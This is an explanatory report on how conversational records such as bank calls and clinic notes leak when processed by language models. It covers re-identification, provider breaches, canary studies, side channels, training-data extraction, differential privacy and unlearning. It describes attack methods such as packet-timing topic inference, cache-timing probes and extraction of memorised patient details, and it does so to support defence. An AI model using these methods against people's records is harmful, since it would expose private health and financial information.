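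When the rewriting model had the exact list of 15 kinds of detail to hide, the attacker re-identified 2% of people whose details the transcript stated plainly. When the list had a random five of the 15, the attacker re-identified 44%, so the model did no better than the average of the 12 simpler tools. These rates are useful only for comparing tools, because the researchers chose people whose details were almost unique. But the gap between them is why a bank should list what its callers reveal, such as a separation or a relative's address, before it asks a model to rewrite anything.

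Details that a transcript only implies are harder to hide. The attacker re-identified 32% of people from the original versions of such transcripts, and an average of 28% after one of the 12 simpler tools had processed them. Repeated rewriting with the full list reduced the rate to 18%.

If the bank only wants to know how many customers dispute gambling payments, it can extract the amount, the type of merchant and the outcome from each call, and give the analyst those three columns instead of rewritten transcripts.

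### Limiting who can try

The usual reply to these experiments is that de-identification was never meant to be the only safeguard. An attacker needs the text and some outside information to compare it with, and an organisation can restrict access to both. For example, it can let approved researchers read redacted notes on its own computers, with no web access and no way to copy files.

In one comparison, Wen and Li found that masking the text and removing web search gave more protection together than either did alone. GPT-4.1 Mini, an older and weaker model, named 42.0% of people in the 143 interviews when it had web search and the text was unchanged. Masking alone reduced this to 26.6%, removing search alone to 11.2%, and both together to 5.6%. Stronger models rely less on search because their training has already given them information about many public figures. Without search, three of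 them named 15–28% of the people in the full set of 822 interviews.

Jiang and colleagues criticise Safe Harbor but accept part of this reply. They want stricter access for riskier data, vetting of researchers and regular outside audits, and they want hospitals to tell patients that de-identification lowers the risk without eliminating it. For Helen, restricting access matters more than another round of redaction, because Daniel can recognise the story if he sees the transcript. The bank should also keep the transcript away from employees who know the couple.

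Once an organisation publishes a dataset, it can no longer restrict who reads it or what they compare it with. Some scientists in Anthropic's interviews described work that journals were still reviewing, and Li warns that a search may identify these scientists once their papers appear.

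## Choosing where the text is processed and who keeps copies

Helen's bank can keep her transcript away from employees who know the couple, but it can't set access rules inside another company. Whoever runs the model can read the transcript and keep a copy, even if her name has been redacted.

### Six places to run a model

| Option | Who can read the text | Usual logs | What the customer can check |
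|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot, such as an employee's personal ChatGPT account | The provider, and anyone who gets into the account | The whole chat, usually until the user deletes it | Almost nothing, since the employer can't see the account |
| Business API, a paid connection between the organisation's software and a provider's model | The provider and its suppliers | Often prompts and answers for about 30 days, unless the contract forbids it | The contract and outside auditors' reports |
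| Marketplace that routes requests to many providers | The marketplace and every company it passes the text to | Different at each company | Very little, sometimes not even the companies' names |
| Private cloud, where the organisation runs a model on rented servers | Its own staff, and in principle the cloud company's administrators | Whatever the organisation sets up | Its own software and logs, but not the cloud company's machines |
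| Own hardware | Its own staff | Whatever the organisation sets up | Everything |
| Confidential computing, on rented servers whose chips shield data during processing | Its own staff, if the shielding works | Whatever the shielded software records | Which software is running |

Consumer chatbots are the worst choice for conversational records. A doctor who pastes the record of Mr Reyes's visit into a personal account gives the patient's health information to a company that has no contract with the clinic. The company may also train on the chat unless the doctor has opted out. The clinic can't ask for deletion because it doesn't know the chat exists.

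An organisation that uses a business API has a contract with the provider, but only indirect evidence that the provider keeps to it. An auditor's report describes the provider's controls and how well a sample of them worked over some period, but it can't confirm that the provider has deleted a particular transcript.

An organisation that runs the model on its own hardware doesn't have to rely on such promises. But it can use only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and many of the strongest models aren't available in this form. It also has to secure the servers itself. A small clinic with one part-time administrator may do this worse than a large cloud company, so its records could be less safe on its own servers.

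Companies also use the label "private cloud" for services in which the cloud provider runs the model. For example, Azure OpenAI runs inside a customer's Azure account, but Microsoft may still capture text that its misuse checks flag. A bank should therefore ask who operates the software that receives the prompt.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store prompts and answers after it has served the request. The promise usually applies to particular services, and some services can't work without storage, such as a chatbot that shows users their old conversations.

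Batch processing is the exception most likely to affect a bank. To sort a year of complaints, the bank can upload one file with thousands of transcripts and collect the results hours later, often at a lower price. The provider must store the file until processing finishes, and may keep it until the bank deletes it.

### The theft of Notion's chat transcripts

Notion sells an app for team notes and documents, with a built-in chatbot called Notion AI. The app's Insights feature showed administrators how their teams used the chatbot. For this feature, Notion stored chats and sent them to Fireworks AI for a model to classify. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers.

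Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep Notion's data, but Notion later discovered that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*). An endpoint is an address to which software sends a particular kind of request.

Fireworks had two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, someone used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, attackers got into a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines, then into the machines themselves (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data (Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies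 Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

The November dates below come from a notice by Notion (2026):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks discovers the misuse of its credentials |
| October 23–24 | Attackers breach the cloud company, then reach Fireworks' development machines |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of data, which Notion finds to be artificial test data |
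| November 3 | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| November 4 | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| November 6 | Fireworks warns that attackers may also have accessed customer data |
| November 8 | Fireworks confirms which data the breach affected |
| November 9 | Notion contacts affected customers |

Notion acted quickly once it knew, but the attackers had probably taken the transcripts in October. The company's notice doesn't specify which break-in exposed them. If it was the second, customers learned of the theft 16 days later. Deleting the chats on November 4 could protect them only from later intruders.

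Notion reports that the incident affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. A workspace can belong to one person or a large company, so this figure doesn't show how many people or conversations the theft involved.

### What "unattributable" meant

According to Notion, the transcripts were "unattributable" for the vast majority of affected workspaces, meaning they had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. They also lacked the results of tool calls, such as documents the chatbot had looked up. But they contained everything that users had typed and the chatbot had answered.

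If Helen's bank removed the customer number from her call but left the words unchanged, the transcript would be unattributable in this sense, even though it would still contain her first name, the last four digits of her card and her sister's street.

The stolen chats contained similar details. AiSeek's *Notion AI conversation records may have been viewed by a third party* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the Nikken Group, a Japanese company, found the names of people at its business partners in its affected chats. Some chats also contained API keys, which are passwords that one program uses to access another. According to *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026), Notion reported that keys for other companies' services were exposed.

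Cornelißen explains that workspace owners could download a list of affected members with the number of affected entries for each. Notion itself must therefore have had some way to connect the chats to people, perhaps by comparing them with its own stored copies.

### Why the promise failed

Fireworks and Notion describe the retention differently. According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Fireworks says that its inference service, which runs models on request, keeps no data by default, and that it has no evidence that prompts or answers were stolen. However, the transcripts stolen from Notion consisted of prompts and answers.

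Batch files would explain the contradiction. Fireworks' chief executive, Lin Qiao, said that batch jobs need stored files and that customers have to delete them, according to EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place*. Fireworks offers an account-wide zero-retention setting that blocks these jobs, but it is off by default and doesn't erase files uploaded earlier. Classifying stored chats is typical batch work, and after the breach Fireworks temporarily stopped customers from uploading their own datasets for batch jobs. If Notion's chats were in such files, Fireworks may have counted them as datasets Notion had stored, while Notion counted them as data Fireworks had promised not to keep.

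Qiao added that OpenAI, Amazon and Google handle batch files in a similar way. A bank with a zero-retention contract should therefore list every endpoint its software uses and get the provider to confirm in writing what each one stores. If the bank needs batch jobs, its software should delete the input and output files as soon as it collects the results, then check that they are gone.

Cornelißen points out that Notion promised its largest customers zero data retention only for requests to outside model providers. The promise didn't cover features for which Notion had to store data, including chat history and Insights. An administrator who saw "zero data retention" in a product description could easily have assumed that nobody kept the chats.

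### Keys that lead back to the customer

A provider may also hold credentials for its customers' systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares accounts from Uber and Cursor, which makes a code editor, after both traced security incidents in the same period to Fireworks. An attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud storage area that Uber had built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

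At Cursor, an attacker used a key issued to Fireworks to open a store of coding agents' activity records. The attacker then used other credentials left in those records to plant a tampered extension, which Cursor's servers delivered for about 11 hours. David cautions that no company has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents.

A bank might give a provider an access key to collect transcripts from the bank's storage. The key should open only the folder for the current job, work only from the provider's network and expire when the job ends. An alert for an unusual volume of downloads might catch a thief with a valid key, whereas an alert for failed logins wouldn't.

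### Two million prompts with bait

The security company Dragos looked for leaks at AI providers from the outside by planting canaries in prompts. A canary is a unique fake secret, so any later use of it reveals a leak. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the method, and *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) gives a fuller account of the results.

Over several months, Dragos researchers sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique secret, such as a working key for Amazon's cloud or a link that nobody else knew. When someone tried a key or opened a link, the researchers could look up the request that had contained it and the route that request had taken.

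Many of these requests passed through several companies. A router forwards each prompt to one of many models, sometimes through a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request. That seller may use another company's servers. Every company along the way can read the whole prompt and answer. Of about 2,000 routes traced, several hundred ran through a system that nobody could identify. One router also forwarded prompts to a marketplace it hadn't disclosed.

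The researchers found that at least three providers had been breached, and none knew until Dragos told them. Attackers made tens of thousands of attempts to use a couple of hundred stolen cloud keys, some within hours. The most worrying result for customers is that the providers didn't know, because a provider can't warn them about a breach it hasn't noticed.

The researchers also marked some prompts for zero data retention, and one AI lab visited links from roughly two-thirds of them. McDaniel explains that a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives the prompt. A router may honour the setting and still pass the prompt to a seller that ignores it.

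### What the canaries can prove

Canaries give stronger evidence when someone uses them than when nobody does:

| Observation | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tries the key | Someone got it from that request | Which company on the route leaked it |
| Someone opens the link days later | Someone kept the link after the request | Whether they kept the rest of the prompt |
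| Nobody uses the secret | Nothing certain | Whether someone stored the prompt or read it |

Researchers can often narrow down the source of a leak by comparing routes. If keys leak from ten routes that share one seller and from no others, the seller is the likely source. The timing of visits to planted links can also show whether someone stored the links. A visit within seconds could come from a safety scanner or from a model that opens links to answer the question, and neither needs to store anything. McDaniel reports that automated visitors returned to the planted links on a schedule two or three days after a request, so someone must have kept the links.

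The method would miss most thefts of conversational records. A thief has a reason to try a stolen cloud key, which would set off an alarm, but can read Helen's stolen transcript without setting one off. So the study's count of breached providers is a minimum.

The two-thirds figure comes from a single lab, so it can't be generalized to all AI providers. The 2,000 routes aren't a representative sample of business traffic either. They include routers and resellers that compete on price, while a hospital with a direct contract sends its text to one known company. Dragos and McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, sell security products and so have a commercial interest in reporting risks, but that interest doesn't account for the fact that someone used a key.

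Each additional company that handles a prompt adds risk, even if it is fairly careful. Suppose each company has a 3% chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others. With five companies, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. A direct contract is also easier to check, but it isn't enough. In the Fireworks case, Notion had a direct contract, and the attackers came in through Fireworks' own supplier.

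A marketplace is therefore a poor choice for transcripts unless the customer can restrict it to named providers and turn off automatic switching to others. Even then, the marketplace is one more company that can read the transcripts.

### When a court orders a provider to keep logs

A lawsuit that doesn't involve the customer may force a provider to keep data it would normally delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 over training models on its articles. In May 2025, a judge in that case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, since they might show the chatbot reproducing Times articles.

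The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. A small clinic that relied on OpenAI's standard 30-day deletion would have had its text kept longer, even though it wasn't a party to the case.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In November 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifiers. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were unrelated to the case, and proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. The district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

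The lawyers must keep the conversations confidential, so giving them the sample is very different from publishing it. But even if only one conversation in a thousand still contained a name or phone number, the sample would include 20,000 such conversations.

Zero data retention protects well against this kind of order, although a court could still order the provider to start saving text. Running the model in-house removes the provider from the dispute, but a court can still demand the bank's own logs in a case involving the bank.

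### Chats that users made public

Conversations can be exposed without theft or a court order. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini let users create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has the link. A doctor might send one to a colleague and assume only the colleague will see the conversation. By August 2025, search engines had indexed many shared conversations, and public web archives had saved copies.

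In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues analysed 100,342 of these conversations from the three services. They searched the users' messages for private details with pattern rules and a language model, and found a privacy risk in 8,131 conversations (8%). Of these, 49% included details that identified the user, 40% a location, 4% (about 325) financial details and 3% (about 240) health details.

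These counts are approximate because the method agreed with expert reviewers only 77.5% of the time. They also come from people who chose to share a chat and probably left out some of their most private conversations. The 8% is therefore a poor estimate of how often private details appear in the logs of a bank or clinic.

In longer conversations, 60% of the private details came in the last quarter, so a doctor who checks only the opening of a long chat before sharing it would miss most of them. Personal messages were spread evenly in the donated ChatGPT histories, but that study measured a user's whole history rather than single conversations.

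After public criticism, the companies worked to remove shared links from search results. A page can stay online after it is removed from search results, and an archive can keep a copy even after the page is deleted. An organisation can avoid the problem by turning off public links in its business accounts and having staff share conversations through the case system, which checks who is requesting access.

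### Clues in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words that travel between a clinic and a provider, but not the size and timing of each data packet. These can indirectly reveal something about the content, which makes them a side channel. Chatbots make such inferences easier because they usually send an answer a few characters at a time, as the model produces it. Someone who monitors the clinic's network sees a long series of small encrypted packets, and an answer about tremors produces a different series from one about opening hours.

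Microsoft researchers tested this attack, which they call Whisper Leak, on 28 language models in 2025. They trained software to recognise encrypted conversations about one topic, such as money laundering, from packet sizes and timing alone. For many of the models, the software could flag 5–20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms in a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. The attack reveals only the topic and not the words, but that could still harm a clinic's patient, since the topic might be Huntington's disease.

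OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random text of varying length to each packet, so that packet sizes reveal less. Another fix is to send several words at once. The researchers found that each fix reduced the leak without eliminating it. If nobody needs to read a summary as it is generated, the bank can turn off streaming and receive the whole answer in one response. An eavesdropper can then learn little more than the answer's total length and how long it took.

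### Shared caches

Providers can leak information through a cache. When many prompts begin with the same text, the model's calculations for that opening are identical, so the provider saves work by storing and reusing them. An answer that uses the cache starts sooner, which can reveal that an earlier prompt began with the same text.

If customers share a cache, one can test a guess about another's prompt by sending a possible opening and measuring how quickly the answer starts. A fast answer suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. The openings have to match exactly, so an attacker has no realistic chance of guessing a whole phone call this way. A clinic's standard form is an easier target. If every prompt begins with the same instructions followed by the patient's name and diagnosis, an attacker who knows the form and the name has only the diagnosis to guess.

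Stanford researchers tested providers in 2025 and found caches shared between customers at seven of them, including OpenAI. Several providers changed their systems after the researchers told them. Giving each organisation its own cache fixes the problem but reduces the provider's savings from caching. A customer can also put a secret random string at the start of all its prompts, so that its own requests still match one another but an outsider's guesses don't match them. Cached calculations may be kept for minutes or hours after the request, so the customer should ask whether a zero-retention promise covers them.

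### Checking the machine instead of the promise

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer use someone else's servers without trusting the people who run them. Ordinarily, a server has to decrypt a transcript in memory before the model can process it, and an administrator who controls the server could read it there. Confidential computing uses special processors that keep that memory encrypted and block other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own, from reading it.

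The customer also needs to check that the server works this way. The server's processor produces a signed report, called an attestation, containing a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The customer's software checks the signature against the chip maker's records and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved. It sends the key that unlocks the transcript only if both match.

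The attestation report identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. If the approved program writes every prompt to an outside log, the attestation will still be valid and the provider will still have a copy. Someone the customer trusts must therefore inspect the code, and inspect it again when the provider updates it. The shielding also covers data only while it is in the protected memory, so it doesn't hide packet sizes or protect a summary that the bank stores in its own case system.

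Confidential computing is also vulnerable to physical access. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to monitor the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from recent Intel and AMD systems and could forge attestations. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protections. The attacker must be able to open the server, so confidential computing still protects better against remote intruders and curious administrators than against a dishonest data centre operator.

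Protected memory could have helped in a case like Notion's if Notion had encrypted its files and released the key only to approved software running in that memory. The attackers would then have copied files they couldn't read. Protected memory alone would not have secured readable files on a disk.

### Matching the place to the job

Helen's bank can run different jobs in different places. Sorting last year's complaints by topic is simple and not urgent, so a modest open-weight model on the bank's own hardware can do it. Because the job uses every transcript, running it there keeps the largest collection of calls inside the bank.

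A live assistant for case workers may need a stronger model, but it sends only one call at a time. The bank can remove identifiers from each call, then send it through a direct business API with zero data retention, using endpoints that don't store files. A breach at the provider would then expose the few calls in progress, or anything the provider had kept despite its promise.

The clinic may be too small to run its own servers safely. A scribe company with a business associate contract is a reasonable choice for Mr Reyes's visit, provided the clinic finds out which model provider the company uses and how long each keeps the recording, the transcript and the draft.

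## Training a model on transcripts and notes

If a scribe company trains a model on the transcript of Mr Reyes's visit, the model may be able to reproduce parts of the transcript even after the company deletes the recording, the transcript itself and the draft.

### Why a model memorises records

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. During training, software gives the model the start of a text and checks how much probability the model assigns to the actual next token. The software then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise that probability.

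Most of what a model learns from a bank's calls is common to many of them, such as the question "What's the best number for you?" But only Helen's call follows "my sister Ruth's on" with "Alder Street". No other call helps predict the street, so training can raise the street name's probability only by storing the link between those words. *TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation in this way, as the part of each record that the other records don't explain.

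### What raises the risk

Developers usually run the training data through the model several times, test each version on records they held back, and keep the one that predicts those records best. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on student essays, artificial job applications and medical case reports. They found that memorisation kept rising until the models had been trained for about ten times as many passes as the best-predicting version, so stopping at that version avoided much of it.

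Stopping training at the usual point does little to keep a model from memorising rare secrets. In one test, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for a job applicant's favourite number, which was a random four-digit number that didn't appear in the application. The model had memorised these numbers almost perfectly by the usual stopping point. Training continued that long because the other 1,980 examples kept improving the model's overall results, and each extra pass gave it another chance to memorise the numbers.

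Real hospital records show a similar conflict. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system to diagnose patients. In one model, copying rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the records, but diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh, so the developers couldn't have had the best accuracy without the copying.

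Memorisation also increased with higher learning rates, which make each adjustment to the model larger, and with smaller datasets. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on 500 visits therefore puts each patient at more risk than a hospital group that uses 500,000.

Earlier research found that models memorise duplicated text more readily, but *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak link between repetition and memorisation for names in 26,306 German discharge summaries. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Names in page headers appeared very often, yet the model memorised them only when the learning rate was raised about tenfold.

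Model size is also an unreliable guide to how much a model will copy from its training data. Li and colleagues found that a medical model with 70 billion weights copied about twice as much from clinical guidelines as the version with 7 billion. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when they stopped training on time.

A model can also leak names that its task never requires it to write. Szep and colleagues trained a model to write follow-up plans from discharge summaries, with patients' names only in the input. They then gave it the text before a name and the name's first letter. It completed 91 names correctly, compared with 25 before training. However, the correct completions included only 15 different names both before and after training, and a model can guess a common name without having memorised anyone's record.

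### Extraction and membership inference

Extraction means recovering training text from a model. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues used only prompts to extract exact passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's contact details. Nasr and colleagues did the same with a commercial chatbot in 2023.

Medical models also leak in this way. Li and colleagues prompted one of their fine-tuned models with parts of the 10,000 training records. Its answers reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, consisting of 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers also read 200 answers that overlapped noticeably with the records and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of drug use. Redacting the training text would have removed many of the identifiers but few of the other details.

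Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker already has the record, or a good guess at it, and compares the probability the model assigns to it with the probability from a reference model that was not trained on it. If the reference model gives "Alder" a 1 in 50,000 chance of following "my sister Ruth's on", and the bank's model gives it a 1 in 20 chance, Helen's call was very probably in the training data. Membership inference is harmful mainly when everyone in the training data shares something sensitive, as in the earlier example of a model trained only on records of people with Huntington's disease.

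An attack's average success rate can hide a much higher risk to some people. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe a 2026 audit of medical imaging models, published in *Nature*, in which the attack barely beat chance overall but was almost always right for some patients. Those patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups.

### What an appointment reminder can unlock

Attackers rarely have the opening of a patient's note. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni et al., June 2026) tested what attackers with less information could learn. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small US family practices. The notes still contained names and dates, and every patient had at least one of six sensitive diagnoses: depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, bipolar disorder,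 HIV or an abortion.

The researchers gave the model increasing amounts of information about a patient and had it write a note. Another model, whose less reliable verdicts a person reviewed, judged whether the note attributed a particular diagnosis to the patient. The scores below are averages over the six diagnoses, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

| What the attacker knows | Who might know it | Diagnosis score |
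|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job and number of children | An acquaintance | 0.53 |
| The same, plus the name | An acquaintance | 0.57 |
| The same, plus some of the medication | A pharmacist or carer | 0.59 |
| Name, birth date, last visit date, doctor and practice | Billing staff, family, or anyone who sees an appointment reminder | 0.74 |
| The same, plus the main complaint from the last note | Someone with part of a leaked note | 0.72 |
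| The same, plus the history of the current illness | Someone with more of that note | 0.71 |

With only the public details, an average of 4.8% of the generated note matched the patient's real notes word for word, counting only matches of at least 30 tokens. With the most information, the average was 85.6%. Adding the appointment details produced the largest increase. At that level of information, 95.9% of the generated notes contained copied text, and each of those contained text from an average of 2.81 of the patient's real notes. Someone who saw a reminder for one visit could therefore get text from notes on the patient's other visits.

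A model might guess a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex without having memorised anything. To rule this out, the researchers compared patients in the training data with patients outside it, matched on age, sex and number of notes. With public details, the average score was the same for both groups. With appointment details, it was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, and 0.32 higher for HIV.

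These scores cover only generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis. When given appointment details, the model mentioned HIV for 62 of 200 patients, and everyone it described as having HIV did have it. But nearly half of these 200 patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of patients in the training data. In an ordinary clinic, even a few false positives could outnumber the correct disclosures.

Much of the copied text revealed nothing about the patient. Doctors' software fills notes with standard phrases such as "negative for chest pain". Using rules to recognise these phrases, the researchers found that they and appointment details together made up 36% of the copied tokens. They also found that 45% of the copied passages appeared in other patients' training notes too. Counting every copied word as a leak would therefore exaggerate the harm.

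Copying within one patient's chart is more worrying. Doctors often paste text from an old note into a new one, so the same text appears several times in the training data. Of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes. A developer can reduce this repetition by removing pasted paragraphs before training.

The results probably overstate the risk from a carefully trained product. The researchers tested the model after three passes through the training data, although its predictions on held-back notes were best after the first pass and got worse over the next two. They also used unredacted notes and didn't train the model further to behave as an assistant. That training might make it less likely to continue a note word for word.

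### Possible leaks and plausible ones

An attacker who already has half of a patient's latest note can extract the most text from the model, but few people have that much of a note. Many more could see an appointment reminder. In their August 2026 framework, Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore consider both what leaks and what the attacker already knows. A technically possible leak is a plausible disclosure only if someone in that setting could realistically have the information needed to extract the text.

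In one example, a company offers a public tool for writing sample clinical notes. A user asks for a note about a woman in her thirties seen at a certain hospital in March 2024 with certain findings, and the tool returns a near-copy of a real note. The note doesn't name the patient, but she has posted online about her symptoms and the hospital, so a reader could connect the note to her posts. If the tool were available only inside the hospital, the same output would reach only staff, though some of them might know her.

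The framework also requires testers to check for coincidence, since models sometimes produce text that closely matches a real document that wasn't in their training data. Testers therefore need that data to confirm a leak. A clinic that buys a model usually doesn't have the data, so it should ask the developer for test results at each level of attacker knowledge.

### Limiting the influence of one record

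Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect the result of training. During each training step, the software caps the size of the adjustment that any single record can cause, then adds random noise to the total. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, M the training process and S any set of possible results. The process is differentially private if

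P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection but requires more noise. When δ (delta) is 0, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. A δ above 0 allows a small departure from this limit, and developers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people in the data.

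Suppose that, without Helen's call, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that training produces a model that reveals Alder Street in response to a certain prompt. Adding her call can raise this to at most 2.7 in 10,000 at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is about 30%, which is a weak guarantee, although the real chance may be far lower.

Repeated training on the same data weakens its privacy protection. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the privacy losses from several analyses of the same data accumulate. The simplest calculation adds them together. If the bank trains a new model every quarter at ε = 2 and uses the same call each time, that call has a total ε of 8 by the end of the year.

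### What counts as one record

A differential privacy guarantee depends on what the developer counts as one record. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) divided articles into pieces of 512 tokens and protected each piece. If a bank did this with call transcripts, it would split a long call into several records, all of which might mention the same address.

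With δ = 0, someone with k records has a limit of e^(kε) instead of e^ε. A customer with eight calls, each protected at ε = 1, has the same weak guarantee as a single record at ε = 8. Patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had an average of 14 notes each. At ε = 1 per note, the limit for a patient with 14 notes would be about 1.2 million.

The bank should therefore count everything from one customer as one record, which researchers call user-level privacy. It can also cap the number of calls it uses from each customer, so that it can add less noise. User-level privacy gives weaker protection to facts that also appear in other people's records. Luis's diagnosis is in his own chart and in his brother's, so a per-patient guarantee protects it less than the stated ε suggests. A clinic that knows which patients are related could count a family as one record.

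### The accuracy that privacy costs

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. They then had it write articles on the same topics and checked what share of its statements were correct. The results for articles on AI were:

| Training | Correct statements |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% |
| Fine-tuning without differential privacy | 37.7% |
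| Fine-tuning at ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuning at ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning brought no benefit on these articles, but on science articles it kept about a third of the gain. In a separate test with invented facts, a smaller model learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when each fact appeared 60 times in every pass. The models also wrote false statements in place of what they had failed to learn, which in a medical summary could include an invented drug dose.

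Differential privacy should reduce a model's performance less when the task depends on patterns common to thousands of records, such as sorting complaints by topic, because no single record matters much. Szep and colleagues found that it reduced one measure of name leakage from the German discharge summaries by over 60%, more than any other method they tried. But training was unstable, and results varied considerably between runs.

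Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a less demanding defence without a formal guarantee. They split the data in half, train a reference model on one half and train the final model on the other. A penalty applies whenever the final model assigns a token more probability than the reference model does. Both halves contain phrases such as "what's the best number for you", so the penalty mostly affects details such as Alder Street instead. In the test with 20 favourite numbers, the defence removed nearly all the measurable memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. They haven't tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

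### Deleting a record from a trained model

Deleting Helen's transcript from the bank's storage does not change the model's weights. Her call, like every other call, contributed tiny adjustments to a huge number of weights, so there is no separate entry to remove. Later training on other material may not remove its effect either. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the passages a medical model could reproduce were the same before and after fine-tuning on a new task, although these passages came from clinical guidelines, not patients' notes.

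The most reliable solution is exact unlearning, which usually means training the model again without the record. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing model to suppress what it learned. It costs much less, but tests on medical records have gone badly. Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *AMNESIA*, trained a model on 8,820 published patient notes and used four methods to make it forget between 5% and 25% of the patients:

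| Method | Result for randomly chosen patients |
|---|---|
| RMU | Kept its knowledge of other patients but forgot very little |
| SimNPO | The same |
| KL-Min | Forgot the patients but produced repeated words instead of useful answers |
| GradDiff | Worked fairly well up to 15% of patients, then failed like KL-Min |

Davoudi and colleagues also asked new questions about the patients the models were meant to forget. They concluded that the models had forgotten particular questions and answers, but that other questions could still retrieve the information in the notes. An auditor who repeats only the questions used for unlearning could wrongly conclude that it worked.

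Compressing a model can also undo approximate unlearning. Companies often compress models by rounding their weights to save memory, which is called quantisation. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.43 to 0.41 and compression rounds it to the nearest tenth, the result is 0.4, the same as it would have been without unlearning. *QUAIL* (2026) found that with 4-bit compression, which leaves only 16 possible values, more than 99.9% of weights could round to the same value as before unlearning. In some settings, over 80% of the forgotten knowledge came back. *DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that 8-bit compression was harmless, but that no method combined strong forgetting, useful answers and resistance to 4-bit compression.

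Some newer unlearning methods hold up better when the model is compressed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that after 4-bit compression, a score for word-for-word memory of news articles rose only from 1.1 to 5.8 out of 100, and the score for books didn't rise. Anyone who relies on unlearning should test the compressed version that users will query.

Even exact unlearning, which means retraining the model without the deleted text, can expose that text if someone keeps the old model. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave an attacker the first half of each deleted passage. On one test set, the attacker recovered the exact second half of 0.4% of passages from the retrained model and 10.1% from the old one. With both models, the attacker recovered 22.4%, because the differences between their predictions pointed to the deleted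 text. Retraining therefore protects deleted text well only if the developer also destroys every copy of the old model, which is impossible once the public has downloaded it.

A developer can make later deletion easier by leaving the original model unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of additional weights, on the records. To remove Helen's call, the bank deletes the adapter and trains a new one without it. The bank needs a list of the calls used to train each adapter, and it must delete her call from the training dataset as well as from the case system.

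### Training, retrieval or prompting alone

An organisation can avoid these problems by not training on its records. The alternatives are to put one record in the prompt with instructions, or to use retrieval:

| Approach | Where the information stays | How to delete a record | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
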